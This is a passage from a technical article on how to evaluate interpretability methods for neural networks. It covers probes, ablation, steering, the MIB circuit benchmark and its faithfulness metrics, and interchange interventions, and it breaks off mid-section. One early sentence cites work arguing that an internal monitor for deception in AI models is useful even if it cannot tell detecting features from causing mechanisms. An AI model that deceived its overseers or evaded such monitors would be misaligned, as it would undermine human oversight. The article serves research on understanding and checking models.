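# Matching interpretability tests to their purpose: localisation, control and explanation

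## What interpretability studies are for, and why the purpose decides the test

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training on data sets the strengths of the connections between them. Developers choose the training procedure, but they do not write the steps by which the finished model translates a sentence or answers a question, and mostly they do not know them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those steps by examining the computation inside the network. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the effort to work in the 1980s on how networks represent concepts, although most of the methods now in use date from the past ten years or so.

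People look inside models for different reasons. An engineer may want to know which part of a model produces an unwanted behaviour. A company may only want the behaviour to stop, while an auditor may want to know why it occurs and whether it will happen again. A method can do one of these jobs well and fail at the others, so a good score means little unless we know which job the test measured.

### The aims and their claims

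Localisation means finding the parts of a model that produce a behaviour or hold a piece of information. Localisation studies usually claim that these parts cause the behaviour and that the rest of the model contributes little or nothing to it. The process is similar to closing radiator valves one at a time to find out which radiator keeps the bedroom warm.

Control means changing what a model does by acting on its internals. A claim of control is a prediction about how a particular change to the internals will alter the output. The prediction can be correct without explaining how the model normally produces that output. Similarly, an electric heater can warm a bedroom, but it reveals nothing about how the central heating warms the room, because it is not part of the central heating.

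An explanation is a statement, in words or as an algorithm, of why a model or part of it behaves as it does. An everyday equivalent is "The bedroom goes cold at night because the timer shuts off the boiler at eleven." Anyone who offers an explanation claims that it matches what happens inside the system, so it should correctly predict what happens in cases nobody has tried yet, such as moving the timer to midnight.

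Detection is a more modest aim than any of these. It means reading from a model's internal numbers whether a concept is present, without claiming that the model uses it. This can be enough. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a deception monitor may be useful even if it cannot distinguish features that only recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, since a monitor that flags both will still catch the mechanisms.

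Researchers often don't separate the aims, sometimes on purpose. Huang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, treat localising as diagnosis and steering as intervention, and make them successive stages of a pipeline for improving a model. Experiments on editing stored facts have cast doubt on this order, because locating a fact did not help to change it.

### The basic tools

Nearly all the methods work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. A component is any part of the model that a researcher chooses to study, such as a layer, a neuron, a learned feature, or an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text.

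- **Ablation** replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, often zero or the component's average, to see what the model loses.
- **Activation patching** replaces a component's activation with the one it takes on another input, to measure the component's causal effect.
- **A probe** is a small classifier that researchers train, on labelled examples, to read a property from activations.
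- **A steering vector** is a direction that researchers add to activations to push the output towards a concept or behaviour. One common recipe subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.
- **A sparse autoencoder (SAE)** is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features out of a large learned set. The attraction is that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that the features will be easier to name.

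Sharkey and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". A researcher runs the model on the France prompt but replaces one component's activation with its activation from the Italy prompt. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component matters for the difference between the prompts. The experiment gives no information about what the prompts have in common, such as which components make the answer a city.

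### A network with three components

A very small artificial network shows how these tools can disagree while every measurement is correct. Let the input x be 0 or 1, each half of the time; it might stand for whether a film review is favourable. The network has three components, h1 = x, h2 = x and h3 = 0, and its output is

y = h1 + 0·h2 + 2·h3.

On every real input, then, y = x. The table gives the result of applying three of the tools to each component.

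| Component | Can a probe read x from it? | Output after setting it to 0 | Output after adding 1 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Yes, perfectly | 0 for every input | x + 1 |
| h2 | Yes, perfectly | x (no change) | x (no change) |
| h3 | No, it is always 0 | x (no change) | x + 2 |

A probe that answers "favourable" whenever h2 exceeds one half is always right, which fully supports a claim of detection but not the claim that the network uses h2. The network multiplies h2 by zero, so neither ablating h2 nor patching in its value from another review changes the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) also warns that a successful probe of a language model establishes that information is present, but not that the model uses it during generation. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about which components matter causally, and then testing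 those hypotheses with interventions.

Ablating h1 removes the behaviour, so h1 is necessary for it. Ablating h2 and h3 together leaves y = x, so h1 is also sufficient. This is about as strong as evidence for localisation gets. But ablating h1 does not alone show that h1 carries the information about the review. In a different network whose output is g·x, where g equals 1 on every input, setting g to zero would also remove the behaviour, although g holds no information about x. Patching would distinguish the two cases. Replacing g with its value from another review would leave the output unchanged, because that value is also 1, whereas patching h1 in the original network turns a 1 into a 0.

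Setting h3 to 1 raises the output by 2, which supports a claim that h3 can control the output. On real inputs, however, h3 is always zero and contributes nothing to the behaviour. Ranking the components by how much a change of fixed size moves the output would put h3 at the top, with twice the effect of h1. Worse, setting h3 to one half when x = 0 gives y = 1, exactly the output that the network produces by itself for a favourable review. An experimenter who looked only at outputs could not tell that the change had come through a component the network never uses on real inputs.

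When the purpose is explanation, a test that only checks predictions on ordinary inputs cannot distinguish a true account of the mechanism from a false one. "The network copies its input to the output through h1" is true and "the network averages h1 and h2" is false, but both predict y correctly for every real input. Their predictions differ only under intervention. If x = 1 and h2 is set to zero, the false account predicts an output of one half, but the network outputs 1. Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only needs to forecast the output on reviews of the same kind can use the false account just as well.

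If the toy network's output were instead the larger of h1 and h2, ablating either one alone would change nothing, and a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours of real models depend on such redundant pathways. A null result from ablating one component is therefore weaker evidence in a large language model than in the toy network.

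### The same gaps in real models

Components like h2 occur in practice. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment on a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter language model from Google. The researchers ranked SAE features by how well they align with the probe's direction, and again by how much they matter to the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%, with a rank correlation of 0.10. Ablating features that the probe shared with the model flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for equally large sets of probe-only features and 1% for random ones. Ablating the probe-only features did change the probe's own reading.

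The probe can still help with localisation. When the researchers also took into account how active each feature was, the selected features flipped the output in 17.6% of cases, against 6.1% for the probe's top features by geometry alone. The probe's direction was roughly right, but it still took an intervention to show which features the model used. These results come from one probe on one model.

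*Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a similar gap between detection and control in Gemma. It concerns the realisation effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks depending on whether a gain or loss is final or still on paper. Gemma's activations contain a readable signal for this distinction, and the signal generalises beyond the prompts used to find it. However, adding the corresponding direction to the activations does not reliably change the model's risky choices. The paper concludes that causal control should be a necessary condition for claims about mechanism. The toy network supports this condition, but not the stronger rule that control is also sufficient. Failure to steer through h2 rightly counts against h2, but successful steering through h3 would be no reason to believe that h3 is part of the mechanism.

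Steering can also fail because the researchers may have picked the wrong direction or pushed too weakly. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) addresses both possibilities for empathy, which is easy to read from the activations of language models. Its experiments included a direction tied to producing empathetic text, as well as ablation and addition at every layer, but automated empathy scores still shifted at most partially. The paper also cites earlier work in which the same kind of manipulation showed that a direction for sentiment was causal. A probe's accuracy therefore does not establish whether the concept it detects can be used to steer the model.

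### Evaluation that starts from purpose

The argument that a test should fit its purpose comes from research on explainable AI (XAI) and is older than most of these tools. XAI aims to make models' decisions understandable to the people who build, use or are subject to them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant, and that their motives were "diverse and occasionally discordant". Some wanted grounds for trust, while others wanted hypotheses about causes in the world, assurance that a model would work well in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a check on fairness. In his account, these motives all involve a mismatch between the score that a model maximises in training and what people care about once they deploy it.

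One of Lipton's examples, from work by Caruana and colleagues, is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This matched the records, in which asthma patients died less often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, but using it to decide who should get less treatment would have been dangerous. Lipton advised that a paper offering explanations after the fact should set a clear objective and show that its explanations meet it. He also warned that explanations built to satisfy people could be plausible but misleading.

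Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned this into a scheme for evaluation with three levels:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts the explanation in front of real experts doing a real task, for example doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they do it better.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. A participant might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change in the input to alter the output.
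- **Functionally grounded** evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as how few terms it contains.

The proxies are inexpensive to use, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model or explanation. They argued that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". A paper about reliability would be criticised for reporting only accuracy, and they wanted interpretability papers held to the same standard. They left open which proxies suit which applications. To find out, they proposed a large matrix with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and each method's measured performance on each task in the cells. They admitted that this would be expensive, since every cell needs its own experiment.

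In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) complained that researchers were still proposing explanation techniques without saying what they were for. They proposed going "from purpose to benchmark", which means choosing the purpose first and deriving the evaluation from it. If a technique is meant to help with debugging, researchers should study whether developers debug better with it. If it is meant to estimate a property of the process that generated the data, they should run a simulation in which that property is known and measure the error.

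Their best example is counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different about a person for the model to decide otherwise. Suppose a model rejects a loan application but would have approved it if the applicant were younger. An explanation meant to help her succeed next time should leave age out, because she can't become younger, but one meant to help her contest the decision should include it, because it may be evidence of discrimination. Both explanations can be true of the same model, but a benchmark that ranked them on one scale would have to penalise one of them for including or omitting age, even though that choice suits its purpose.

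*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far the field has taken this advice. The researchers examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed new methods, 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and 11% included a study with users. These percentages are rough, because a language model read the papers and its agreement with the researchers, 88%, was measured on a sample of only 25 answers. The researchers also surveyed 34 people who had used explainability methods in their work. Just over half named debugging as a goal, somewhat more named trust or understanding patterns in data, and 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

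None of these works was mainly about ablating attention heads or steering language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues even exempt research on model internals from their criticism where its main goal is scientific understanding. But the principle applies to ablation and steering too, and the toy network is a reason to think so. The probe, the ablation and the push each gave a correct result, but each result would mislead anyone asking a different question.

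### What a benchmark fixes

A benchmark is a shared test that lets researchers compare methods under the same conditions. To build one, they must choose at least the data, models, metric and baselines, and each choice makes the test better suited to some purposes than others.

The purpose of a study also determines what data it needs. Comparing the Italian and French prompts identifies components that carry information about the country. Pairing "the capital of France is" with "the currency of France is" would instead identify those that carry information about what is being asked. A benchmark for control needs prompts on which the model does not already behave as desired, and unrelated tasks that would reveal collateral damage. A test of an explanation needs inputs that were not used to write it, preferably including some for which rival explanations lead to different predictions.

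Researchers can compile a simple program into the weights of a small network, or train a network to follow a chosen algorithm, so that they know the right answer in advance. This supplies the ground truth that Freiesleben and König found missing from most XAI benchmarks, and it suits tests of localisation and of explanations of mechanism. But researchers can't use such a small network to check whether steering leaves a chatbot's prose fluent. Sharkey and colleagues add that relying on toy models and conveniently simple tasks may favour methods that do not carry over to the systems people worry about.

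**Metric.** Two apparently small choices can decide the result here. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a component as

necessity = 1 − (average of M after ablation) ÷ (average of M before ablation),

where M is some measure of the behaviour. Apply this to h1 in the toy network. If M is the size of the output, its average is one half before ablation. Setting h1 to zero brings it down to 0, for a necessity of 1. Setting h1 to its own average, one half, leaves M at one half, for a necessity of 0, even though the output no longer depends on the input at all. If M is instead the share of inputs for which the output equals x, zero-ablation gives a necessity of one half (the network is still right whenever x = 0) and average-ablation gives 1. The component has not changed, and its score has covered the whole range.

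Metrics can also conflict because they measure different properties. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) compares two image classifiers, one of which scored better on "localization". In that paper, the term means the overlap between the explanation's heatmap and a region annotators had marked. Three other metrics, which track the model's output as parts of the image appear or disappear, ranked the two classifiers inconsistently. The paper recommends reporting such disagreement and treating a gain on one kind of metric as a gain only in the property it measures.

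Methods built for different aims usually have their own metrics, a problem that Barez and colleagues call utility ambiguity. Researchers score SAEs on how accurately and how sparsely they reconstruct activations. They score circuits, which are subsets of components and connections that supposedly carry out a task, on how much of the behaviour the subset recovers. They score steering vectors on how much the model's behaviour changes. All of these methods can be used to steer a model, but readers can't tell from the published scores which one would do it best.

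A baseline is the simpler method that a new one has to beat, and the sensible choice again depends on the aim. For localisation, it might be a random set of components of the same size, like the random features that flipped Gemma's output 1% of the time. For explanations in a real application, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested comparing against explanations written by people. For control, the obvious baseline is often prompting. A steering vector that easily outperforms a random direction may still have little practical use if a one-line instruction to the model achieves the same change.

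## Testing whether the right components have been found

The most direct test of a localisation claim is to disable everything except the parts that supposedly produce a behaviour and see whether the behaviour remains. Researchers usually state such a claim as a circuit, which specifies connections as well as components, because one component can send information to many others and only some of those connections may be used for the task.

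Until recently, most papers ran this test in their own way on one or two tasks, so it was hard to tell which method of finding circuits worked best. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which tests every method with the same models, prompts and metrics. One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for locating a single concept.

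### How the circuit test works

The circuit track has four tasks. Models do arithmetic, answer multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object (the prompt contains the answer), answer school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), and identify indirect objects. A typical prompt for the last task is "Nick and John went to a car dealership, where Nick offered a nail to", which should end with "John". The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion. The benchmark leaves out pairs of model and task where the model can't do the task, such as GPT-2 on the colour questions, where it gets 6% right, because there is no point looking for a circuit in those cases. Eleven pairs remain.

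Every prompt comes with a counterfactual input, a slightly altered version that changes what the model should answer or removes the basis for answering. In the names task, a third name replaces the repeated one: "Nick and John went to a car dealership, where Bob offered a nail to". Nothing in this prompt favours John over Nick.

1. The method under test gives every connection a score for how much it matters to the model's preference for "John" over "Nick".
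2. The researchers build circuits of several sizes from the scores, from 0.1% of the connections up to 50%, and add the whole model as the last point.
3. They run the model on the original prompt, but every connection outside the circuit carries the value it would have had on the counterfactual prompt.
4. They measure how much of the preference for "John" remains.

The measure of preference, m, is usually a difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words. Here it is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Nick". Faithfulness in MIB is then

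f = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅)),

where C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every connection carries its counterfactual value. Suppose the whole network prefers "John" by 4, the empty circuit has no preference, and the circuit prefers "John" by 3. Then f = (3 − 0) ÷ (4 − 0) = 0.75. A circuit with f = 0 does no better than the empty one, and a circuit with f = 1 has exactly the preference of the whole model.

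Most of the competing methods differ in the first step. The exact way to score a connection is to patch it alone and see how m changes, but a large model has far too many connections for that. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For each connection, it multiplies the change in the sending component's activation between the two prompts by the slope of m with respect to the receiving component's input. A slope measured at one point can mislead. If m has levelled off there, for instance, the slope is near zero even though removing the connection would change m a lot. A refinement called EAP-IG (for integrated gradients) therefore averages the slope over several points between the counterfactual and the original, and MIB used five points.

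### Why there are two scores

Faithfulness can exceed 1. Take a variant of the toy network whose output is y = 3·h1 − h2, where h1 and h2 both equal x. For x = 1, the network outputs 2. A circuit that keeps only h1 and sets h2 to its counterfactual value of 0 outputs 3, so f = 1.5. Leaving out h2 is fine if the purpose is to find the parts that support the behaviour, but it is a mistake if the purpose is to account for what the network does, because h2 is part of the reason the output is 2.

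Mueller and colleagues found that earlier studies had used the word faithfulness for both purposes, and sometimes searched with one in mind and scored with the other. They therefore defined two metrics, with k as the share of connections in the circuit:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR)** = ∫ f(C_k) dk, the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, and circuits that beat the whole model earn extra credit.
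- **Circuit-model distance (CMD)** = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best, and it counts overshooting as an error.

Using an area means that nobody has to decide how large a circuit should be before comparing methods. In practice the researchers measure f at a few sizes and apply the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its ends. Suppose two methods give these results:

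| Share of connections kept | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, method A | 0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| f, method B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The intervals have widths 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so

CPR of A = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.08

CPR of B = 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875.

For CMD we need the distances from 1, which are 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for A, and 1, 0.1, 0 and 0 for B:

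CMD of A = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.28

CMD of B = 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.125.

A scores better on CPR and B scores better on CMD. B's two scores add up to 1, as they always do when f never exceeds 1. A's add up to 1.36. When both scores come from the same circuits, a sum above 1 means that at least one circuit has overshot the whole model.

A method that recovers nothing until the circuit is the whole model still gets a CPR of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, all from the last interval, and a CMD of about 0.75. Random circuits got these scores on GPT-2. Circuit sizes below 5% of the connections, where a person might hope to study the circuit by hand, make up only a twentieth of the area.

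A method's CPR and CMD are usually measured on different circuits. MIB computes CPR on circuits built from the connections with the highest scores, but for CMD it uses those with the largest absolute scores, so that harmful connections are included too.

### What MIB found

The best method overall was EAP-IG-inputs, a version of EAP-IG that varies only the model's input and lets the other activations change as a result. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 for arithmetic in Llama to 0.22 for the harder science questions, while random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. EAP-IG-activations and uniform gradient sampling came close on CMD. The first varies the activations layer by layer, which takes longer. The second learns which connections to keep by evaluating many of them together, which needs more memory.

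Methods that score components instead of connections mostly did badly, because every connection leaving a component they keep counts towards the circuit's size in MIB. But on the colour questions in Llama, one such method had the highest CPR, at 1.87 against 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs, though its CMD was worse, at 0.33 against 0.14. So the conflict between A and B also occurs in real models.

Searching with counterfactual values also worked better than searching with average values. For the names task in GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactuals and 0.29 with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the final test also uses counterfactuals. Part of the advantage may therefore come from searching under the same conditions as the test.

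Exact patching measures the effects that EAP only estimates, yet its results were surprisingly uneven. It had the best CMD for the names task in GPT-2, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, against 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection alone, which poorly predicts the effect of removing many at once. For example, in the network that outputs the larger of h1 and h2, only patching both destroys the behaviour.

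There is also a private test set, which for the names task contains names absent from the public data. On that task, the CPR of EAP-IG-inputs on GPT-2 barely changed, from 1.85 to 1.89. On the harder science questions, it fell from 0.98 to 0.31, not far above the 0.25 of random circuits, although the method's CMD stayed at 0.22. Success on new prompts depends on the task and the metric.

### A model with a known circuit

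All these scores measure how well a circuit performs, but they can't show whether the model actually uses that circuit, because nobody knows which one it uses. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, avoided this problem by building 86 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that contain circuits they had chosen.

Compiling programs directly into transformers produces networks very different from trained ones, since most of their weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues instead trained networks to follow the programs. They assigned each step of a program to particular parts of the network, then ran both the program and the network on two inputs and swapped the value of one step between the runs. Training penalised the network whenever its output differed from the program's. Unassigned parts could still affect the output, so the researchers also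 swapped the activations of those parts and penalised any change that resulted.

On 16 of these networks, ACDC, which patches connections one at a time while working back from the output, clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, and plain EAP did badly. Gupta and colleagues suspect that their training left the networks with very small gradients, which hurts methods that rely on gradients. This weakens their argument that the benchmark is a worst case and that a method that fails on it will therefore also be unfaithful in large models. A method might fail on these networks because of how they were trained and still work on an ordinary one. The networks are also tiny, and each performs only one task.

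Mueller and colleagues trained a six-layer model for the names task with the same recipe. Since they knew which connections belonged to the circuit, they could score methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. The table shows these scores alongside those for the same task in GPT-2.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CPR, GPT-2 (higher is better) | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) |
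|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of single connections | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| EAP, average values | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Exact patching is the best method in the GPT-2 columns but the worst in the last column, where it ranks false connections above true ones more often than not. Information flow routes, which follows similarities between activations without intervening on the model, finds the known circuit as well as the benchmark's overall winner. EAP finds that circuit better with average values than with counterfactual ones, although counterfactual values work better in GPT-2.

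One small artificial model is limited evidence about the methods. Random rankings should average 0.5, so the 0.44 suggests a fair amount of noise. ACDC's success on Gupta and colleagues' networks also shows that patching real connections can find a built-in circuit. Still, these are the only scores in the benchmark that compare a circuit with a known answer, and the methods that do well on them differ from those that do well on faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to test whether a circuit in an ordinary model is complete, meaning that it contains every part that matters.

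### The 2025 shared task and later results

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop, a meeting on the analysis of language models, held a competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, combined existing methods. Their best entry averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a slower method that gradually prunes connections. To save time, they started the pruning from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. The entry had the highest CPR in the competition, with 2.43 for the names task in GPT-2 against 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. On the colour questions in Qwen, the lead was much smaller, at 1.19 to 1.16. The team submitted results for only three of the eleven pairs.

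Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they built circuits from them. They had noticed that the same connection could help on some prompts and hurt on others. For CPR, they recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training prompts and dropped connections whose sign kept changing. For CMD, they reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful connections and filled the rest by size of effect. They also used an optimisation program to choose all the connections at once instead of adding them one by one. This entry did especially well on CMD, although the gains were often a hundredth of a point, and on the colour questions in Llama it scored 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

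A third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored entire paths from input to output. Their method reached a CMD of 0.02 for the names task in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen.

Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner, since the best method depended on the metric. They did not compare running times, and many cells in their tables are empty. The small differences also need some caution because old and new methods may have been tested on different prompts. The tables are labelled as private-test results, but the rows for the older methods repeat the figures that Mueller and colleagues gave for the public test set.

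Later papers have used the benchmark outside the competition, and their scores are not always comparable. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports a CPR of 0.97 for EAP-IG-inputs on the names task in GPT-2, while MIB reports 1.85. Both report a CMD of 0.03. Since 0.97 and 0.03 add up to 1, the circuits in *Circuit Fingerprints* probably never overshot the full model's performance, perhaps because the paper used one set of circuits for both metrics. If so, a new method with a CPR between the two scores could look like a big improvement over *Circuit Fingerprints* but a clear failure compared with MIB.

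*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares its own method, JuntaLearner, with the rival method MAttr on twelve pairs of model and task. MAttr has the higher CPR, but mostly because of overshooting. JuntaLearner does much better on CMD, averaging about 0.24 against MAttr's 0.92 (summed over the twelve pairs, 1 − CMD is 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr). These results come from the paper's own untuned runs on the public test set. If MAttr's released circuits contain only the highest-scoring parts, as MIB's recipe for CPR prescribes, some of the CMD gap reflects how its developers selected those parts.

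### How the choice of ablation changes the score

MIB fixes the ablation and the counterfactual for everyone. This makes scores comparable, but those choices may not suit every purpose. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied how they tested circuits that other researchers had published.

Miller and colleagues' main example was a circuit for the names task that Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues kept the circuit, replaced everything else with its average over prompts with three different names, and reported that 87% of the preference for the right name survived. Miller and colleagues changed one part of this test at a time. Cutting connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Replacing averages with activations from another prompt lowered it, and so did ablating at every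 word instead of only where the circuit was supposed to be inactive. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' claim, which was about specific connections at specific words, had a median score well over 100%.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the whole model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the margins first gives 1.75 ÷ 2.05, or 85%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. In the real data, a few prompts had percentages in the tens of thousands. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, a difference that a single score doesn't show.

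Another of their examples shows that a replacement value can add information as well as remove it. The task is to identify which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When every component is set to its average, the model is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When the components are instead given activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model is never right, because those activations push it towards the wrong answer. MIB's formula partly allows for this by measuring each circuit against the empty one, but a circuit found with one kind of ablation can still do badly under the other.

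Miller and colleagues show that even in a compiled network, where the program is known, the correct circuit depends on whether connections are tested by swapping in values from another input or by setting them to zero. One such network reports the share of letters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same for every input, so a swap changes nothing and the connection seems irrelevant. Setting the value to zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection essential. Earlier researchers had defined the "true" circuit with zeros in mind but then tested search methods that used swaps, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on connections and marked them against the circuit that swaps imply, all three methods recovered it exactly.

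The choice of ablation is therefore partly a choice of task. Miller and colleagues recommend setting activations to zero if the circuit should include the parts that decide the next word is a name, and replacing them with averages if it should include only the parts that pick the right name. The InterpBench networks have the same ambiguity. Gupta and colleagues trained them by swapping activations between inputs, but when they set components to zero instead, parts outside the intended circuit also affected the output.

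The counterfactual narrows the task further. In MIB's names task, the original prompt and its partner are identical until "Nick" becomes "Bob". These models process text from left to right, so every activation before that word is the same in both prompts, and swapping those activations removes nothing. Whatever the model does to register Nick and John in the first half of the sentence therefore stays intact whichever circuit is tested, even the empty one. Other studies have left more of the model's computation intact than this. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) notes that one influential earlier paper left roughly the first quarter of the model's layers intact when it measured faithfulness.

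### What a high score leaves open

A circuit with f = 1 may not be the only one. In the network that outputs the larger of h1 and h2, a circuit with just h1 reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with just h2. A researcher who found one of them could easily report it as *the* circuit for the behaviour.

Ablating the circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears can catch some of these omissions. It would expose the circuit with only h1, since h2 would still work. But Mueller and colleagues point out that it is easy to damage performance without removing everything relevant. If a model has two independent routes to the answer, each ten steps long, a circuit made of the whole first route and one step of the second would pass both tests despite missing nine steps, because it works alone and removing it breaks both routes.

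A very high score also doesn't mean that the circuit is very good. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms* reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 for sentences that at first invite a wrong reading. By CPR alone, this would have looked like a success, but the researchers took the score as a sign that they had missed many of the features that push towards the wrong reading.

Faithfulness also doesn't show what each component does. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as an algorithm in which some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit's score would have been the same if they had mixed up these roles. Testing the roles requires a different experiment, such as causal scrubbing. Miller and colleagues give the example of a component that is thought to detect whether a number is even. If it does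 only that, replacing its activation for one even number with its activation for another should not change the output. Roles are also harder to identify when components are large, because knowing that a large component matters reveals little about what it computes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that circuits in MIB mostly consist of whole attention heads and MLPs (the blocks of neurons between attention layers), which are much larger than single neurons.

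Finally, the test measures only how much of the model's existing behaviour the circuit preserves. The circuit's components keep their normal activations, or take ones that result from changes elsewhere in the network. In the first toy network, h3 would not be included in any circuit, yet changing it had the largest effect on the output. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour would therefore need to test that directly, even if the circuit has a perfect score.

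## Testing whether a concept or a fact has been located

Researchers sometimes go further than locating a circuit and claim that part of a model represents a particular concept or fact. They might claim that a few directions in a model's activations hold the digit to carry in an addition, or that certain weights hold somebody's email address. MIB's second track tests claims about concepts in activations. Testing claims about facts in weights needs a different approach, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact.

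### Swapping one variable

To test whether a model represents the carried digit, we first need a guess at the algorithm that uses it. Mueller and colleagues use the algorithm taught in school, which adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if they come to ten or more, then adds the tens digits and any carried 1. The carried digit is a causal variable, meaning a quantity in a proposed algorithm that a model may or may not represent.

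The test, called an interchange intervention, makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the model, then compares the results. In one of MIB's examples, the base input is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual input is 30 + 47.

1. The algorithm runs on 17 + 25. The ones digits make 12, so it carries 1 and outputs 42.
2. The algorithm runs on 30 + 47. The ones digits make 7, so it carries 0.
3. The algorithm runs on 17 + 25 again, but with the carried digit set to 0. The ones digit of the answer is still 2, but the tens digit is now 1 + 2 = 3, so the output is 32.
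4. The model runs on 17 + 25, but the part of its activation that supposedly holds the carried digit takes the value it had for 30 + 47.
5. If the model also outputs 32, the pair counts as a success.

An output of 42 would suggest that the swapped part has no effect on the answer. An output of 77 would suggest that the swap transferred the whole answer, not just the carried digit.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the intervention succeeds. MIB also calls this score faithfulness, although it measures how often answers match and is not the ratio used for circuits. The researchers leave out pairs where the model gets either sum wrong without the intervention.

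How impressive a score is depends on which pairs are used. Half of MIB's addition pairs are random, and in about half of those, both sums carry the same digit, so the output should not change. The remaining pairs are chosen so that the carried digit changes while most other things stay the same, such as 17 + 75 with 11 + 71. The expected output for that pair is 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so copying the model's entire answer across would pass. An intervention that did nothing would therefore score about 25% overall, and one that copied everything would score about 50% if the other chosen pairs resemble this one.

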